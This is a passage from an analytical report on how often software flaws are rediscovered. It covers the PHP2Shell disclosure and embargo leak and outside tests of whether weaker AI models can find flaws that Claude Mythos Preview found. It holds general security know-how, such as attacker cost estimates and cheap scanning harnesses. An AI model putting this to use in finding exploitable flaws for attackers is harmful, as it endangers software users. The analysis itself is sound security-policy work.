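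Researchers were disputing whether flaws are sparse or plentiful long before these studies. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that finding and fixing flaws does little good in the long run, because fixing a flaw that nobody else would have found protects few people. Herr and colleagues recount that Andy Ozment answered him the same year with a count of Microsoft's security bulletins, in which just under 8 per cent of flaws had more than one credited finder. Ozment and Stuart Schechter later estimated that the OpenBSD operating system had at most 0.033 reported flaws per 1,000 lines of code, or about one in 30,000 lines. Their estimate left out unreported flaws, including a 27-year-old one that was already in OpenBSD and that Claude Mythos Preview later found.

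Ablon and Bogart also summarise a disagreement from 2014. Dan Geer thought flaws were sparse enough for the US government to corner the market in them, which it couldn't do if sellers could always find more. Bruce Schneier thought they were plentiful, so two parties' stocks would overlap little. Three years later Schneier co-authored the Harvard paper, which found more overlap than most earlier estimates. As the arithmetic shows, his earlier view and the paper's finding could both be correct.

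The value of a head start with a restricted model depends on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, other finders will often hit the ones the model has found, so withholding the model won't keep those flaws secret for long. But each fix also removes a good part of what attackers could find, so defenders gain a lot by using the model first. If flaws are plentiful, most of the model's findings will stay secret until the makers publish them. This protects people less than it seems to, because an attacker with a weaker model can find other flaws in the same program. So even when a low collision rate shows that a particular flaw is likely to stay secret, attackers may still have others to use. Ablon and Bogart concluded that a serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target.

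### What the rates imply for unfixed AI-found flaws

AI models have found about 4,450 flaws that have been reported to software makers but not yet fixed. At RAND's headline rate of 5.7 per cent a year, other people would find about 65 of them within three months and about 250 within a year. The other rates from the two studies give very different numbers.

| Rate applied to 4,450 flaws | Found by others in three months | Found by others in a year |
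|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly check of the stock (5.7%) | about 65 | about 250 |
| RAND, 90-day check of the stock (0.87%) | about 40 | – |
| RAND, first year after discovery (21%) | about 230 | about 930 |
| Harvard, Chrome (9.5%, then 10.2%) | about 420 | about 450 |
| Harvard, Android (20.2%, then 21.9%) | about 900 | about 970 |

The three-month figures in the first and third rows assume that collisions are spread evenly over the year.

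The Harvard rates come from the more similar situation because they cover flaws that, like the 4,450, have been reported but not yet fixed. But far more people search Chrome and Android for flaws than search a typical open-source project, so these rates are probably too high for most of the list. RAND's first-year rate seems the most reasonable of the five for new flaws that get less attention. At that rate, other people would find several hundred of the flaws within a year, and most would still be known only to the finder and the maker. Any flaws that attackers found and kept secret would add to the several hundred.

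All of these rates describe human finders, and they may be too low now that AI models can search as well. In the simple formula, the chance that one particular person finds a given flaw is $b/N$. If $m$ people search independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{b}{N}\right)^{m}$$

If a program has 10,000 flaws and each searcher finds 100 of them at random, one other searcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding a given flaw. The chance that at least one of fifty other searchers finds it is about 40 per cent. AI models make searching much cheaper, so more people can do it and each can search more code.

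AI systems that look for flaws may also resemble each other more than human researchers do. BUSBY's flaws probably lasted as long as they did partly because its researchers worked differently from the people who report flaws to makers. Two parties using the same public model, or models with similar training, are more likely to notice the same mistakes, which makes the covariance larger. A model found all 4,450 flaws, so they are not a random sample of all flaws and include only kinds that at least one model can find.

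But if a model found some of these flaws only because it was stronger than anything outsiders have, weaker models will rarely rediscover them. The human rates don't measure how often this happens. Better evidence comes from reports made after AI models were in use for finding flaws, such as those from the several finders of the PHP2Shell flaw in autumn 2026.

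## PHP2Shell: several finders of one flaw in autumn 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, including Wikipedia and every site built on WordPress. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released fixes for two related vulnerabilities, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. By then three parties had reported the underlying mistake, and somebody had apparently been trying to exploit it since 17 October. The maintainers, some of the finders and a company accused of breaking the embargo have all given accounts, so outsiders can follow the overlapping discoveries almost day by day.

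### Who found the flaw

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the problem in 2024 while fixing another issue found by an outside audit. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that PHP could be left in a corrupted state when a request ran out of memory, but nobody could show how an attacker would use this. Every possible fix also had drawbacks, such as breaking third-party extensions. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled and restarted for months.

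The foundation, a non-profit that pays some of PHP's developers, also had the code scanned with Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. The flaw became its top priority only in August, so the scan had apparently not produced a way to exploit it. The foundation credits three other parties with showing how serious the flaw was.

Calif, a security firm, began auditing PHP on 30 July under Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme for open-source software. On 11 August it reported that an attacker could use the flaw to run code on a server. According to the foundation, OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. OpenAI added further ways to attack the flaw on 18 September. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) gives the same dates for Calif and Wiz but only the September date for OpenAI. The foundation works closely with the team that received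 the reports, so its dates are probably right. If so, three parties reported the flaw within 13 days.

AI played a part in all three efforts. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, write that frontier models helped Wiz find the vulnerabilities and adapt working exploits to several applications within hours. They think that building such an exploit was previously at the limit of what human researchers could do. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, partly credits AI for Calif's exploits. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. It is unclear from these accounts how much the models did without human guidance.

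It is also unclear how independent the finders were. Calif was working in OpenAI's programme, so Calif and OpenAI had the same reason to examine PHP that summer, and they may have used the same models. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the programme gave open-source projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models, and that OpenAI and Wiz "later verified" what Calif had found. If they only checked Calif's result, there was no collision, but the foundation's word "independently" and Wiz's own account suggest otherwise.

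The three parties found the same root cause, though some of them may have found different individual bugs. Wiz describes four exploitable bugs, which PHP grouped under two CVE numbers, and says that more variants exist. The root cause matters more for secrecy, because an attacker needs only one of the bugs and a proper repair removes them all.

The August reports are weak evidence against restricting models, because at least one of the three finders had developed a restricted model and another was working in that developer's programme. The reports show that well-equipped teams can find the same flaw at nearly the same time, but they don't show what an outsider with a weaker model would have found.

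### A hint and one night's search

Chainguard, which sells ready-made software packages that it keeps free of known vulnerabilities, was a fourth party to find the flaw, after hearing that it existed. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, reports the timeline that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, gave. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night the company searched PHP with its own tools, a frontier model and a basic prompt, and found the flaw. It received the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report.

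Chainguard's hint identified only the project, which is a very large place to look. But Chainguard also knew that the project contained a serious flaw, and a searcher who knows that won't give up after a few empty runs. CERT/CC's warning against teasing describes this risk. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," says Moussouris, who has organised disclosures since 2008.

The story warrants caution. Lorenc told it while defending a decision to publish the fix early, and the ease of the search was one of his three justifications. Only "some" of Chainguard's findings matched, and Barnes does not report how many did not or how many of those were false alarms. Chainguard might have struggled to pick out the important finding if the full details had not arrived the next day.

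What the episode shows also depends on whether the model, which Barnes does not name, was publicly available. If it was, then by October restricting a model no longer kept a skilled company with a small hint from finding this flaw. If access was restricted, the episode shows only that one user with privileged access can repeat another's work.

### How the embargo broke

So many parties had to know about the flaw in advance because the PHP project publishes source code, which other organisations turn into the packages that people install. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the foundation, explains in Barnes (2026), *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, that the fix had to pass through Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, and that firewall companies needed time to prepare protection for sites that would update late. Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's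 board, said close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo.

The two CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. A forum user later admitted breaking the embargo without knowing it existed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. PHP announced that fixes were coming and brought the release forward by a day. Half an hour later, Calif mistakenly posted a video demonstrating an attack. Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, more than six hours before everyone else was due to release theirs. Dusch objected that people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program, into an exploit much faster than before.

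Moussouris compares this with a flaw in the internet's address system that Dan Kaminsky found in 2008. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public, but a security company published the details by accident 13 days after the patches came out. Embargoes therefore leaked long before AI models could find flaws. Moussouris thinks they will now leak more often, because each additional finder might reveal the details.

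The number of finders may matter less than who they are. If each of 100 vendors has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

Three more parties raise it only to 64 per cent. But finders learn the details first and have a discovery to show off. Here, both the hint to Chainguard and the video came from the finders.

### Many attempts and a dispute over harm

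Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaw on Saturday 17 October, four days before the patches (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Amazon could recognise the attempt because it was among the companies preparing defences under the embargo. It could not tell whether the attempt would have worked against a real system (EconoTimes, *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts*, 2026). Several security companies also saw attempts before the patches were released (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026).

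Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that heavy activity began shortly after the patches came out and that attempts had reached the millions by the next day. That figure is a poor measure of harm, because one person with a script can make a great many attempts, and researchers looking for unpatched servers can trigger the same alarms as criminals.

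Lorenc said that several vendors had confirmed real exploits by the evening of 20 October, and gave this as a reason for publishing early. Adermann called the claim false, saying that the vendors had reported only probing and attempted attacks, and that nobody had reported a successful attack by the time of the release. Dusch checked several supposed exploits posted on social media and found that they worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

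One report of a successful attack appeared, but its source retracted it, and some experts doubted that mass exploitation was happening. Whittaker concluded on 30 October that a wave of mass hacks had been "largely averted". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then confirmed exploitation, so some attacks worked, though this is compatible with Whittaker's conclusion.

By December the trade press was asking whether the response had been an overreaction (Irei 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The low level of known harm doesn't settle the question. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Firewall companies had protection ready. The exploit was also hard to build, since Wiz had to combine several flaws and adapt the result to each target. Any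 of these could explain why so many attempts failed.

### Independent discovery or a leak

Attackers could have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from somebody who already knew. The dates rule out some routes for the attempt that Amazon saw on 17 October.

| How an attacker could have learned of the flaw | Possible from | Early enough for 17 October? |
|---|---|---|
| A search without any hint | Any time | Yes |
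| Details from someone under the embargo | August | Yes |
| A search after a hint | 16 October, perhaps earlier | Yes |
| CVE numbers online | 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | No |
| Calif's video | 20 October | No |
| Chainguard's early release | 21 October, 07:41 UTC | No |
| Official patches | 21 October, about 14:00 UTC | No |

The public leak cannot have caused the first attempt, which came three days earlier, but a private leak could have. By mid-October many people in many companies knew the details, and at least one researcher had been dropping hints. Amazon may instead have seen a defender testing whether a new firewall rule worked.

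The timing is slight evidence against criminals having found the flaw without a hint. Calif reported the flaw on 11 August, and the first known attempt to exploit it came 67 days later, when the number of people who knew about it was near its highest. If criminals could easily have found it unaided, one might expect some attempts in August or September. But companies could spot an attempt only once they knew what to look for, so earlier ones may have gone unnoticed. A capable attacker who had found the flaw alone would also have had good reason to use it sparingly.

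It is impossible to separate the causes of attacks from the afternoon of 20 October onward. An attacker that evening might have started from the CVE numbers, the video, a private tip or an earlier discovery, and by the next afternoon everyone could read the patch. The best sign of independent discovery would be an early attack that used a bug none of the embargoed reports had described. Without such an attack, the case shows that several defenders found the flaw and that its details leaked, but not that any attacker found it independently.

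### Whether collisions are now more common

Moussouris expects many more cases like PHP2Shell, because people with AI tools are all auditing the same foundational software. Wiz found that the flaws were more than a decade old, yet three parties reported them within two weeks, soon after models had become good enough to help exploit them. When a new tool reaches many people at once, they may all find the same old flaws at about the same time, in which case a steady yearly rate would describe the risk poorly.

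One case can't establish a trend, though. Two parties found Heartbleed within days of each other without AI models, and most of the duplicate reports of Chrome and Android flaws in Harvard's data arrived within a month. PHP2Shell is also famous partly because so many parties were involved, so it isn't a randomly chosen flaw.

The maintainers of the Linux kernel treat a flaw that someone found with a large language model as already public. Their reasoning is that if one person's model can find a flaw, another person with the same model can probably find it too, so an embargo mostly delays the repair. But this is a policy and doesn't measure how often people rediscover the same flaw. It makes most sense for flaws that are quick to repair and that a widely available model found. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days from the first report to the release, and the embargo kept the flaw out of public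 view for 70 of them. Had they treated it as public on 11 August, attackers could have studied it while there was no fix to install.

The PHP security team's published figures do not show how many reports were duplicates. Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, writes that AI has made reports much easier to produce and that PHP now receives far more of them. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVE records and closed 106 reports. The 106 include duplicates, reports that were not vulnerabilities, and crashes that the team could not reproduce. The team considers duplicates a serious enough problem to use Daybreak Red, a restricted OpenAI tool, to spot reports that reach the same root cause from different directions.

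More duplicates would not by themselves mean that a given flaw is more likely to have a second finder, because ten times as many reports would include more duplicates even if the rate of duplication stayed the same. Easier searching probably does raise that rate, but these counts can't show by how much.

An October 2026 study of harnesses comes closer to measuring overlap. It compared the flaws found in two runs of the same model, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of flaws found in both runs divided by the number found in at least one:

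$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The index is 0 if the runs have no flaws in common and 1 if they find exactly the same flaws. In the study it ranged from 0.35 to 0.83. If each run finds 100 flaws, two runs share about 52 at an index of 0.35 and about 91 at 0.83. At the low end of that range, defenders who scan only once can miss many flaws that the same model would find on another attempt.

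These figures measure the overlap between runs of one model, not the collision rate between different models. Runs of one model share the same training and therefore the same blind spots, and differ mainly by chance, while models from different companies may find different flaws. Users of different models also choose their own targets, whereas the runs in the study covered the same code. If an outsider has a one in ten chance of ever searching a particular project, an overlap of 52 to 91 per cent would produce a collision for only 5 to 9 per cent of its flaws.

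The index can also mislead when one model is much stronger than the other. Suppose a restricted model finds 100 flaws, and a weaker one finds 20 of those and no others. The index is only 0.2, although the restricted model found everything the weaker one did. Judging a restriction requires knowing what share of the flaws found by the restricted model the weaker one can also find, which here is 20 per cent.

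No figure comparable to RAND's exists yet for the AI era. Calculating one would require a large set of flaws, the date each was discovered, and a record of which ones other people later found independently. Anthropic's public ledger could eventually supply much of this, because it dates each finding before the software's maker hears of it. Once the details are public, researchers could count how many of those flaws somebody else had reported in the meantime. Their count would still miss any flaws that attackers had found and kept secret, as RAND's did.

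## Weaker models tested on the flaws Mythos found

Within days of Anthropic's April announcement, outsiders were showing weaker models the code in which Claude Mythos Preview had found its best-known flaws. Such tests can estimate how many of a restricted model's findings a weaker model could also have made, which collisions can't. The published results range from eight successes in eight attempts to none in nine. Much of the difference comes from how much the testers told the models beforehand.

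### What the testers gave away

AISLE, the security company that argues that harnesses matter more than models, gave the models the most help. Fort showed eight models only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, told them that its input came from the network, and asked them to assess it in one reply, without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, the open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

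The same models' results differed sharply on the OpenBSD flaw. They again received only the relevant code, this time with a hint about the arithmetic, and Fort graded their answers. GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, got an A+. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, got an F for calling the OpenBSD code robust.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test of five models on the same two flaws. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, ran each model eight times per flaw on the whole file, then eight times on the function alone. With the whole file, the models put the right function first in two of 40 runs for FreeBSD and one of 40 for OpenBSD. They mentioned it lower down in another eight FreeBSD runs and ten OpenBSD runs. With the function alone, they made the flaw their main finding in 34 of 40 FreeBSD runs. For OpenBSD, Semgrep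 divided the flaw into three parts. The models found at least one part in 32 of 40 runs but all three in only four, and in one of those four the model then declared the code safe.

Second-hand accounts make these results sound worse than they are. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that no model correctly identified either flaw, and that the models mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed to the function. Semgrep's own headline gives a similar impression, saying that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". But when Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given only the FreeBSD function, they picked it out in all 24 runs, though that is a low bar for a model that has seen no other code. Semgrep also credits all three with recognising the nature of the bug. None earned full marks, because that required stating how large the overflow could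 get. Semgrep's text says DeepSeek R1 failed on the function in all eight of its FreeBSD runs, while its table gives the model credit for three.

In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, the academics David and Gervais (2026) tested GPT-5.5, a Claude model and Kimi K2 on six flaws that they could link to Mythos Preview through public patches and statements. They gave each model only the file containing the flaw and ran three attempts per flaw. An attempt counted as a success only if the model gave the flaw's location, its cause, what an attacker would have to control and the likely effect. The researchers judged each answer by hand. Six of the 54 attempts succeeded, five by GPT-5.5 and one by the Claude model. GPT-5.5 also found one of the six flaws while working on a different one in the same file, but this didn't count as a success.

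swelljoe (2026), in *Will It Mythos?*, put more models through a similar test. This blogger took nine flaws from Anthropic's public list, named the file and gave each model one run per flaw. The best models that completed the test found four of the nine. They included GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper Chinese model MiMo.

Two companies got better results after building more software to run the models on the file. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a harness in which the model divided the file into pieces and separate copies each searched one piece. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 both found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three, but only Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw. Both models also found a certificate-checking flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, every time. They got at most partial results on flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Fort's *System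 Over Model* reports a second AISLE test, in which a simple scanner gave six models the whole FreeBSD file.

| Test and flaw | What the testers gave the models | Attempts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, FreeBSD | Function and its context | 8 models, once each | Finding the overflow | 8 of 8 |
| Fort, OpenBSD | Function and a hint about the cause | 8 models, once each | Fort's grade | One A+, one A−, six from B+ to F |
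| Semgrep, FreeBSD | Function | 5 models, 8 times each | Right function as main finding | 34 of 40 |
| Semgrep, OpenBSD | Function | 5 models, 8 times each | All three parts of the flaw | 4 of 40 |
| Vidoc Security, FreeBSD | File, which the model split up | 2 models, 3 times each | Same root cause | 6 of 6 |
| Vidoc Security, OpenBSD | File, which the model split up | 2 models, 3 times each | Same root cause | 3 of 6 |
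| Fort, FreeBSD, second test | File, in a scanner | 6 models, 3 times each | Finding the overflow | 13 of 18 |
| Semgrep, FreeBSD | File | 5 models, 8 times each | Right function as main finding | 2 of 40 |
| Semgrep, OpenBSD | File | 5 models, 8 times each | Right function as main finding | 1 of 40 |
| David and Gervais, FreeBSD | File | 3 models, 3 times each | Location, cause, trigger and effect | 4 of 9 |
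| David and Gervais, OpenBSD | File | 3 models, 3 times each | Location, cause, trigger and effect | 0 of 9 |
| David and Gervais, four other flaws | File | 3 models, 3 times per flaw | Location, cause, trigger and effect | 2 of 36 |
| swelljoe, nine flaws | File | Once per model and flaw | Accurate description | 4 of 9 for the best models |

None of these tests measured whether a model could find the known flaw when given a whole project. swelljoe argues that naming the file "is not a hint at all", because auditors go through every file anyway. Anthropic's harness also ranked files by how likely they were to contain a flaw, then assigned each copy of Mythos Preview one file to concentrate on. A file-level result therefore estimates what one run would achieve on the right file, but leaves out the cost of the runs on all the other files and the false alarms they would raise.

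### A mistake in one place and a mistake in several

In David and Gervais's test, the models found the FreeBSD flaw in four of nine attempts and the OpenBSD flaw in none. The OpenBSD file is longer, at 4,461 lines against 2,946 for the two FreeBSD files, but length can't fully explain the difference, because no model found a Linux kernel flaw in a file of only 518 lines.

The FreeBSD flaw is contained in a few lines of code. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory and copies data from the network into it without checking that the data fits. A great many published flaws look the same. The only other thing a reader needs to know to recognize this one is that an attacker can choose the length of the data.

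The OpenBSD flaw depends on the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory at a given moment. The system keeps a list of gaps in the data that the other side has received. One check is missing, but this does harm only when the list is in a particular condition and a comparison that works for all ordinary values gives the wrong answer. No single line looks wrong, and Carlini and colleagues call the flaw "quite subtle".

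A model can find a local mistake by comparing a few lines with patterns it has seen before. To find one that is spread out, it has to work out an unstated rule that the code relies on, then think of a sequence of events that breaks the rule. The number of possible sequences grows quickly. Ten successive events that can each go two ways produce 1,024 sequences, and perhaps only one does any harm.

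Semgrep's scores for the OpenBSD function show that the models usually found two of the three parts of the flaw. They found the third, apparently the way a counter wraps round to its starting value, in only four of 40 runs. Fort's hint had pointed to this part. If a model noticed each part half the time, independently, it would notice all three in one run out of eight, and it would still have to see that they combine into a flaw.

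In the file-level test, the models submitted 53 candidate flaws in 54 attempts. David and Gervais say the most common failure was settling too early on something else in the file that looked dangerous. Vidoc's runs on wolfSSL failed later. The closest one reached the right place and noticed a missing check, but misunderstood what the check was for and so got the consequence wrong.

The distinction between local and spread-out mistakes doesn't predict every result. GPT-5.5 found an FFmpeg flaw in two of three attempts, even though the flaw depends on what happens to a piece of memory after the program leaves a function early. Opus 4.6's results are harder to classify because it found the OpenBSD flaw in all three of Vidoc Security's runs but in none of Semgrep's eight whole-file runs. Vidoc split the file, which probably helped, since a piece can be little more than one function. Vidoc also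 accepted an "equivalent root cause", while Semgrep required all three parts for full marks. When Opus 4.6 saw the function alone, it found all three parts once and two parts seven times, and Vidoc might have accepted some of those seven.

Restricting Mythos Preview therefore withheld little more than the location of the FreeBSD flaw, because small open-weight models recognised the mistake once they were given the function. It also withheld some of the skill needed to recognise the OpenBSD flaw, since most models failed even when given the function. It is not known how many of Mythos Preview's thousands of findings resemble each flaw. Anthropic chose the examples it publicised partly because they were impressive, so weaker models may do better on Mythos Preview's ordinary findings than on those examples.

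### Which models took the tests

The results also depend on how new the weaker models were. The paper by David and Gervais labels its results "Claude Opus 4.7" and "Kimi K2", but its methods section lists the identifiers claude-opus-4-20250514 and kimi-k2-0711-preview, which look like models from May and July 2025. If the identifiers are right, the Claude result comes from a model that was about a year old at the time of the test, not from Opus 4.7. The label could instead be right and the identifier a mistake. The bibliography contains a similar mistake, since it credits Fort's post to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders.

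Either way, the Claude model's one success in 18 attempts is poor evidence about Opus 4.7, and "6 of 54" is a poor measure of what public models could do in spring 2026. GPT-5.5's five successes in 18 attempts (28 per cent) are a better guide. GPT-5.5 failed all three attempts on OpenBSD, so the contrast between the two flaws doesn't depend on the doubtful labels.

The Kimi K2 results are still useful as a comparison with AISLE's. In Fort's first test, a model also called Kimi K2 was shown the relevant function each time, and it found the FreeBSD flaw and got an A− on OpenBSD. When Kimi K2 was given only the file, it failed all six attempts on the two flaws. The two tests may have used different versions of the model, but these results are what one would expect if most of the help came from being shown the function.

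All of these tests date from spring 2026 or use models from that time, and stronger open-weight models have appeared since.

### Hindsight, repeats and interested testers

A tester who isolates the right function already knows where the flaw is. Fort acknowledges this and calls his results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unaided scan. The hint in the OpenBSD test is a more serious problem, because someone who didn't know about the flaw would have had little reason to ask about that arithmetic.

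swelljoe's test has a less visible form of hindsight. The nine flaws are ones that Opus 4.7 could identify when pointed straight at them, because the blogger needed models to judge the answers. Any flaw that a strong public model couldn't recognise even with directions never entered the test. Four out of nine may therefore overstate the share of Mythos Preview's findings that public models could reach. The models also had internet access and could have looked up the published flaws, though the blogger saw no sign that they did.

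A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of failing nine times in a row, so nine failures don't show that a model can't find a flaw. With 50 attempts, the same model would have about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. GPT-5.5 cost roughly $3.40 per attempt in David and Gervais's harness, so an attacker interested in one program could easily afford the $170 or so for 50 attempts. But GPT-5.5 submitted 16 candidates in 18 attempts, and at that rate somebody would have to check about 44 candidates from 50 attempts.

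Repeated attempts did help in practice. In comments on Hacker News, the *Will It Mythos?* author reported that Gemma 4 31B, a small open-weight model from Google, consistently found four of the nine flaws when given several tries and occasionally found two more. No model other than Mythos found the remaining three. Hacktron's *Why Mythos doesn't matter for us* similarly found that smaller models run repeatedly can find more known flaws per dollar than larger ones. Hacktron sells a scanning service, and its benchmark consisted of two flaws in a single program.

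Most of the harnesses were also simpler than Anthropic's, which let the model run the program it was examining. The models in Fort's first test could only answer a question. Those in David and Gervais's test could read code but not run the target, and had a limit of 15 minutes for each stage. Failures under those conditions might be due to the harness rather than the model, but the evidence is mixed. When swelljoe tried full coding agents as well as a basic harness, no model did better with the agent and a couple did worse.

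Three of the testers sell security tools, and each concluded that customers need something like its own product. AISLE found that the system around the model matters most. Semgrep found that models do better when conventional scanning software first selects the code, and called this result "not unwelcome". Vidoc found that public models can do the work but that companies need infrastructure around them, which Vidoc offers. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's study when he called Mythos "marketing hype", and he apparently advises AISLE.

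These interests don't make the counts wrong, and the companies also published results that hurt their case, such as Vidoc's report of GPT-5.4's three failures on OpenBSD. swelljoe, who had no product to sell, first suspected that Anthropic was using talk of danger to hide high running costs. After testing, swelljoe was surprised by how hard the flaws were to find, and answered the post's title with "a resounding 'Maybe'".

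### The false-alarm problem

The most damaging evidence about small models came from AISLE itself, after a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function and found that it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both versions through the same group of models. The six models that completed three runs on each version flagged the flawed function in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong about the repaired code in every run, usually because they made up a way around the new check.

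These errors considerably weaken the "eight of eight" result, because a model that flags both versions may not have recognised the flaw. But at least one small open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120b, could tell the two versions apart.

In a real search the problem gets worse, because most code has no serious flaw. Let $\pi$ be the share of functions that contain a flaw, $s$ the chance that a model flags a flawed function and $f$ the chance that it flags a sound one. The share of its alarms that are real is

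$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one function in 1,000 has a flaw. With the rates from AISLE's test, where $s$ is 1 and $f$ is two-thirds, about one alarm in 670 would be real. If $f$ fell to 1 per cent, one alarm in 11 would be real. Reducing false alarms therefore helps far more than raising $s$, which can't go above 1.

The two-thirds figure is probably too high for ordinary code, because a repaired function looks almost exactly like a flawed one, while most functions in an operating system don't handle untrusted data. The other tests from spring 2026 provide little basis for a better estimate. Neither Semgrep nor David and Gervais tested repaired code, though David and Gervais say that a follow-up needs such controls. Of their 53 candidates, six matched the target and one matched another known flaw. Nobody has established how many of the other 46 were real. They had a second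 copy of each model check the candidates, but it sometimes confirmed the wrong ones and rejected ones that resembled the target. A commenter on Hacker News' *Will It Mythos?* also criticized swelljoe's benchmark for including no files without a serious flaw.

Mythos Preview also raised false alarms. Three of its four wrong reports on curl described behaviour that curl's documentation already warned about, and the fourth described an ordinary bug, according to curl's maintainer on daniel.haxx.se (2026). Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that companies testing the strongest models got the best results when experienced researchers separated exploitable flaws from the models' other findings.

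If Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms, as Epoch AI suspects, the re-tests mostly failed to measure it. A later benchmark, Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, measured precision (the share of alarms that were real) and recall (the share of known flaws found) for a kind of web flaw that lets users open other people's records. Mythos did well on precision but came 15th out of 17 on recall, and an open-weight model beat it on both for $4.29 a run. Mythos was available only in Anthropic's own security product, so the ranking reflects that product as well as the model. The benchmark also covers only one kind of flaw, which is quite different from the memory errors in the showcase.

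### Whether a harness can do the pointing

AISLE answered the charge of hindsight by arguing that nobody needs to point a cheap model to the right file if a harness has it examine every file in the project. Fort tested this with the simple scanner, in which small models describe each file, look for flaws and then vote on their findings.

On the FreeBSD file, the six models found the known flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file, so the scanner had removed most of the false alarms seen in the first test. But this control counted only false alarms about that flaw, so it would have missed any others in the 1,653-line file.

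Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using one of OpenAI's cheapest models. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that the scanner ranked highest and reports that a number of them were real, including a 26-year-old memory error and a bug that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. The whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD and all the benchmarks, cost under $100. At $3.40 per attempt, running GPT-5.5 once on each file would cost about $119,000, though ranking the files first would reduce that.

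This is good evidence that cheap models can find some new flaws without being pointed to them, but weaker evidence that they can find the ones Mythos Preview found. Fort does not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its full system, and Fort chose the one it detected most reliably as the published example. He expects the scanner to miss many of the more complex logical flaws. On AISLE's own evidence, a cheap model in a simple harness mostly finds the easier flaws, and a better harness finds more.

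In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar tested a scope between a single file and a whole kernel, running AISLE's scanner on the roughly 50 files of the FreeBSD subsystem that contained the flaw. The scanner used two open-weight models that run on one consumer graphics card. With Gemma 4 31B, it produced 157 candidates and passed 30 as valid. The blogger read all 30 against the code and found one real defect, which wasn't the flaw Mythos Preview had found. GPT-OSS-20b flagged that flaw, but the scanner dropped the finding after a split vote.

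Both misses were partly bad luck. When the blogger repeated the scan of the one file, Gemma found the flaw 17 times out of 17. GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived 11 of 14 repeated votes. The false alarms were a more lasting problem. An extra check on whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw cut Gemma's list from 30 to five, and in a separate test the check kept the real flaw five times out of five. A person still had to dismiss most of the five left on Gemma's list. The blogger teaches a course on building such systems, so this is another result that suits the person reporting it, but anyone can check the published runs.

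Thirty findings in 50 files would mean 21,000 in a kernel of 35,000 files, whereas Fort reported only hundreds. The two scans used different models, and a subsystem that handles network data probably gets flagged more often than the average file. The gap is too wide for either figure to serve as a general false-alarm rate. A success is hard to interpret without such a rate. For example, *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that its harness, running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL flaw that Mythos had reported first. That is cheap, but the price doesn't include the time someone would need to sort that finding from any false ones.

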